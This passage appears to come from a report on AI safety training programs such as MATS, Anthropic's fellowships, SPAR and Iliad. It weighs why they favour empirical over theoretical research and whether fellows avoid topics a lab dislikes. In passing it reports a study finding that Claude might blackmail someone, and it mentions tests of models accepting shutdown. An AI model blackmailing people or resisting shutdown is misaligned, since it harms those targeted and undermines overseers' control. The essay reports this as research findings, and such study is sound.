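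In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how their interpretability team at Google DeepMind shifted over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to a "pragmatic" approach. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, chooses those it is especially well suited to, and measures its progress empirically.

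This was a change from one kind of experiment to another, so it isn't evidence that theory failed. It does show that a lab team can change its methods because of what it has learned, without changing whom it hires. The change can also spread beyond the lab, since Neel Nanda, the first author, runs a stream at MATS. Newcomers benefit from hearing his view early if he is right about what works, but more of them will make the same mistake if he is wrong.

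The weight this explanation deserves depends on whether results from today's models carry over to later ones. A benchmark can show that a model accepts shutdown in 500 situations, but it can't cover a situation nobody thought of or a model that doesn't exist yet. A theorem applies to any machine that meets its assumptions, however capable, but researchers may learn nothing from it about real models if those assumptions are false. People who expect future systems to resemble current ones have good reason to prefer experiments, while those who expect a sharp break have reason to want more theory before it happens.

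### Do applicants prefer experiments?

Applicants may also want to run experiments regardless of what mentors offer. MATS has repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on AI strategy, and its leadership says participants were less interested in them than in its seminars. People who have spent years learning to program may find running experiments more satisfying than reading.

Applicants' preferences depend partly on the job market, though. By one rough estimate, more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work, so learning empirical skills helps newcomers who want a job. A mentor at MATS has pointed out that even when mentors want participants to think carefully, participants' careers benefit most from projects that are easy for others to judge. MATS participants also compete for money to extend their research, which gives them another reason to finish something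 visible.

The programs' short length reinforces this preference, though they can still make room for theory if the mentor doesn't demand a result. The same mentor described a three-month internship in 2017 spent mostly thinking about AI safety. It led to some blog posts and nothing an employer could easily assess, but the mentor believes it encouraged deeper thinking later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose people who would be comfortable working that way.

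A program could separate these explanations by offering every applicant a choice between an experimental project and a theoretical one with the same pay, length and chance of an extension. If few people chose theory, preference would explain much of the tilt, but if many did, the current terms would look more important. None of the programs appears to have tried this.

### The dispute over MATS

The sharpest public criticism of competitive programs concerns MATS. In an online discussion before the winter 2026 program, a critic from Lightcone, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum, argued that the typical participant had become worse over several cohorts. The critic claimed that half of the participants finished the program unable to really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic thought recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than earlier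 ones but contributed less to the field.

The critic blamed incentives. Organizations hiring machine learning researchers have the most money and offer some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs. A program that people use to get those jobs will attract applicants who want them and mentors who need help with machine learning research. The critic expected such a program to produce capable staff but too few people who could lead an organization or judge which problems mattered.

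MATS's leaders rejected the claim about half of the participants and said that technical ability had consistently risen, judging by mentors' ratings, later jobs and coding scores. They attributed what the critic had noticed to a move from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. They agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about whether participants could carry out research, but considered this an advantage. They added that many of the technical mentors the critic admired also believed that people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

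Both sides could be right about their own measure, because a more selective program can admit people with stronger technical skills but a weaker understanding of strategy. If a program selects only on technical skill, and that skill follows a bell curve, accepting a third of applicants, as MATS did in 2022, would admit people who average 1.1 standard deviations above the applicant mean in technical skill. Accepting 4.3%, as in 2025, would raise that average to 2.1. Their average understanding of strategy would differ from the applicant mean by those amounts multiplied by its correlation with technical skill among applicants. With a correlation of −0.2, it would fall from about 0.2 standard deviations below the mean to 0.4 below, while coding scores rose. With a positive correlation, both would improve.

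Nobody has published the correlation between coding skill and safety knowledge among applicants. In two MATS cohorts, the better coders received lower ratings for safety knowledge, which fits the critic's account, but admission decisions could have created that pattern. Mentors' ratings can't settle the question if mentors increasingly rate the skills that the critic considers less important. A short written test on the main arguments about AI risk, given to every cohort at the start and end, would provide more direct evidence.

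MATS's leadership also made a point relevant to the labs. Its selection committee has a large say in the balance between theory and experiments because it chooses the mentors, and the share it accepts fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026. The leadership says the committee considers the diversity of research, and that this has helped raise the number of participants who connect theory with practice, even though their share of the cohort seems to have fallen.

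The balance may change again. MATS's leadership expects AI to take over some of the work of running and refining experiments, which would make strategic knowledge more valuable to mentors. It also expects theoretical ideas to become easier to test as AI agents improve.

### Programs for theory and independent research

Some programs focus on theory, though most seem to be small. Iliad, which focuses on the mathematics of AI alignment, runs a fellowship and a shorter introductory program called the Iliad Intensive. cleverhack lists a November 16, 2026, deadline for both programs in January 2027 and a December 16 deadline for a fellowship starting in February. Iliad doesn't appear to have published its cohort sizes, so it's unclear how much of the gap it fills. Dovetail also offers a fellowship in agent foundations. Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship admits philosophers, but mostly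 to help test and train Claude.

The MATS Residency will accept up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months, which gives them more time than the shorter programs can. MATS says that important problems, such as overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check, often need years of sustained effort. It wants residents to take calculated risks without worrying about unconventional results. It values the quality of their work over titles and formal publications, and will consider people whose best work is confidential or unpublished.

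The Residency has three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people from other fields who need time to build a record in AI safety, Anchor is for researchers who want a two-year staff position with their own agenda, and Incubation is for founders of new agendas or organizations. Any of the tracks could support a mathematician working on theory or an engineer building evaluations. MATS is protecting researchers' independence, which may or may not lead to more theory.

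Thirty places a year is also few compared with the roughly 120 offers MATS made for its summer 2026 program alone. Even if a third of the residents worked on theory, that would be ten people a year. This imbalance may matter less than it seems because one good theoretical paper can change what hundreds of experimenters do, though training few theorists makes such a paper less likely.

The Residency isn't fully separate from the labs either. Its advisors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and government AI institutes in the UK and the US, according to cleverhack. MATS describes the Bridge track as suitable for alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. Some residents will therefore choose their own research questions while hoping to work for a company with views on those questions.

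The first residents MATS chooses from its winter intake will start in early 2027. The topics they choose will be useful evidence about the effect of program length, because MATS will then have run 12-week and much longer programs at the same time. The groups won't be directly comparable, since residents are more experienced, but if residents also mostly choose experiments, a shortage of time can't be the main reason for the tilt.

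### Would fellows avoid questions that a lab dislikes?

The mentor who proposes a project is also well placed to recommend a fellow for a job, so a fellow who hopes for one has a reason to avoid some subjects, even if nobody at the lab would object to them. A fellow who suspected that the lab was moving too fast, for example, might choose a project about lie detection and never raise the concern.

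SPAR's list shows the kinds of questions mentors raise when they don't work for a frontier lab. Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen proposed studying how often safety research makes models more capable. One of his cases was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to work out how governments could monitor chip production if they agreed to halt AI progress. Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety planned to compare the risk thresholds in the labs' own safety policies and propose a common standard.

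None of the projects that Anthropic attributes to its fellows addresses a similar question. Self-censorship is only one possible reason. Anthropic's safety mentors are mostly machine learning researchers, who would be unlikely to propose a study of chip monitoring anyway. The economics and policy workstream, which is closer to these subjects, is also much newer than the safety program.

The fellows' published work, however, is evidence that Anthropic does not punish bad news about its models. The company uses the agentic misalignment study and Petri to attract applicants, though both can make its models look bad.

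However, a lab can benefit from bad news about its models. Finding that Claude might blackmail someone gives Anthropic a problem to fix and supports its argument that safety research matters. Finding that Anthropic's release policy was too weak, or that it shouldn't train its next model, would threaten its business. Nearly all the reassuring evidence consists of findings about models, so we can't infer much from it about whether a fellow could pursue research that criticizes a lab's decisions.

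Researchers could look for self-censorship by comparing the topics chosen by fellows who want to stay at the lab with those chosen by fellows who have a university post to return to. They could also ask former fellows, anonymously, whether they had ever dropped a question because of how the lab might react. No lab appears to have published either kind of study. Studying only lab-run programs would miss some self-censorship, because many participants in independent programs hope to work for the same companies.
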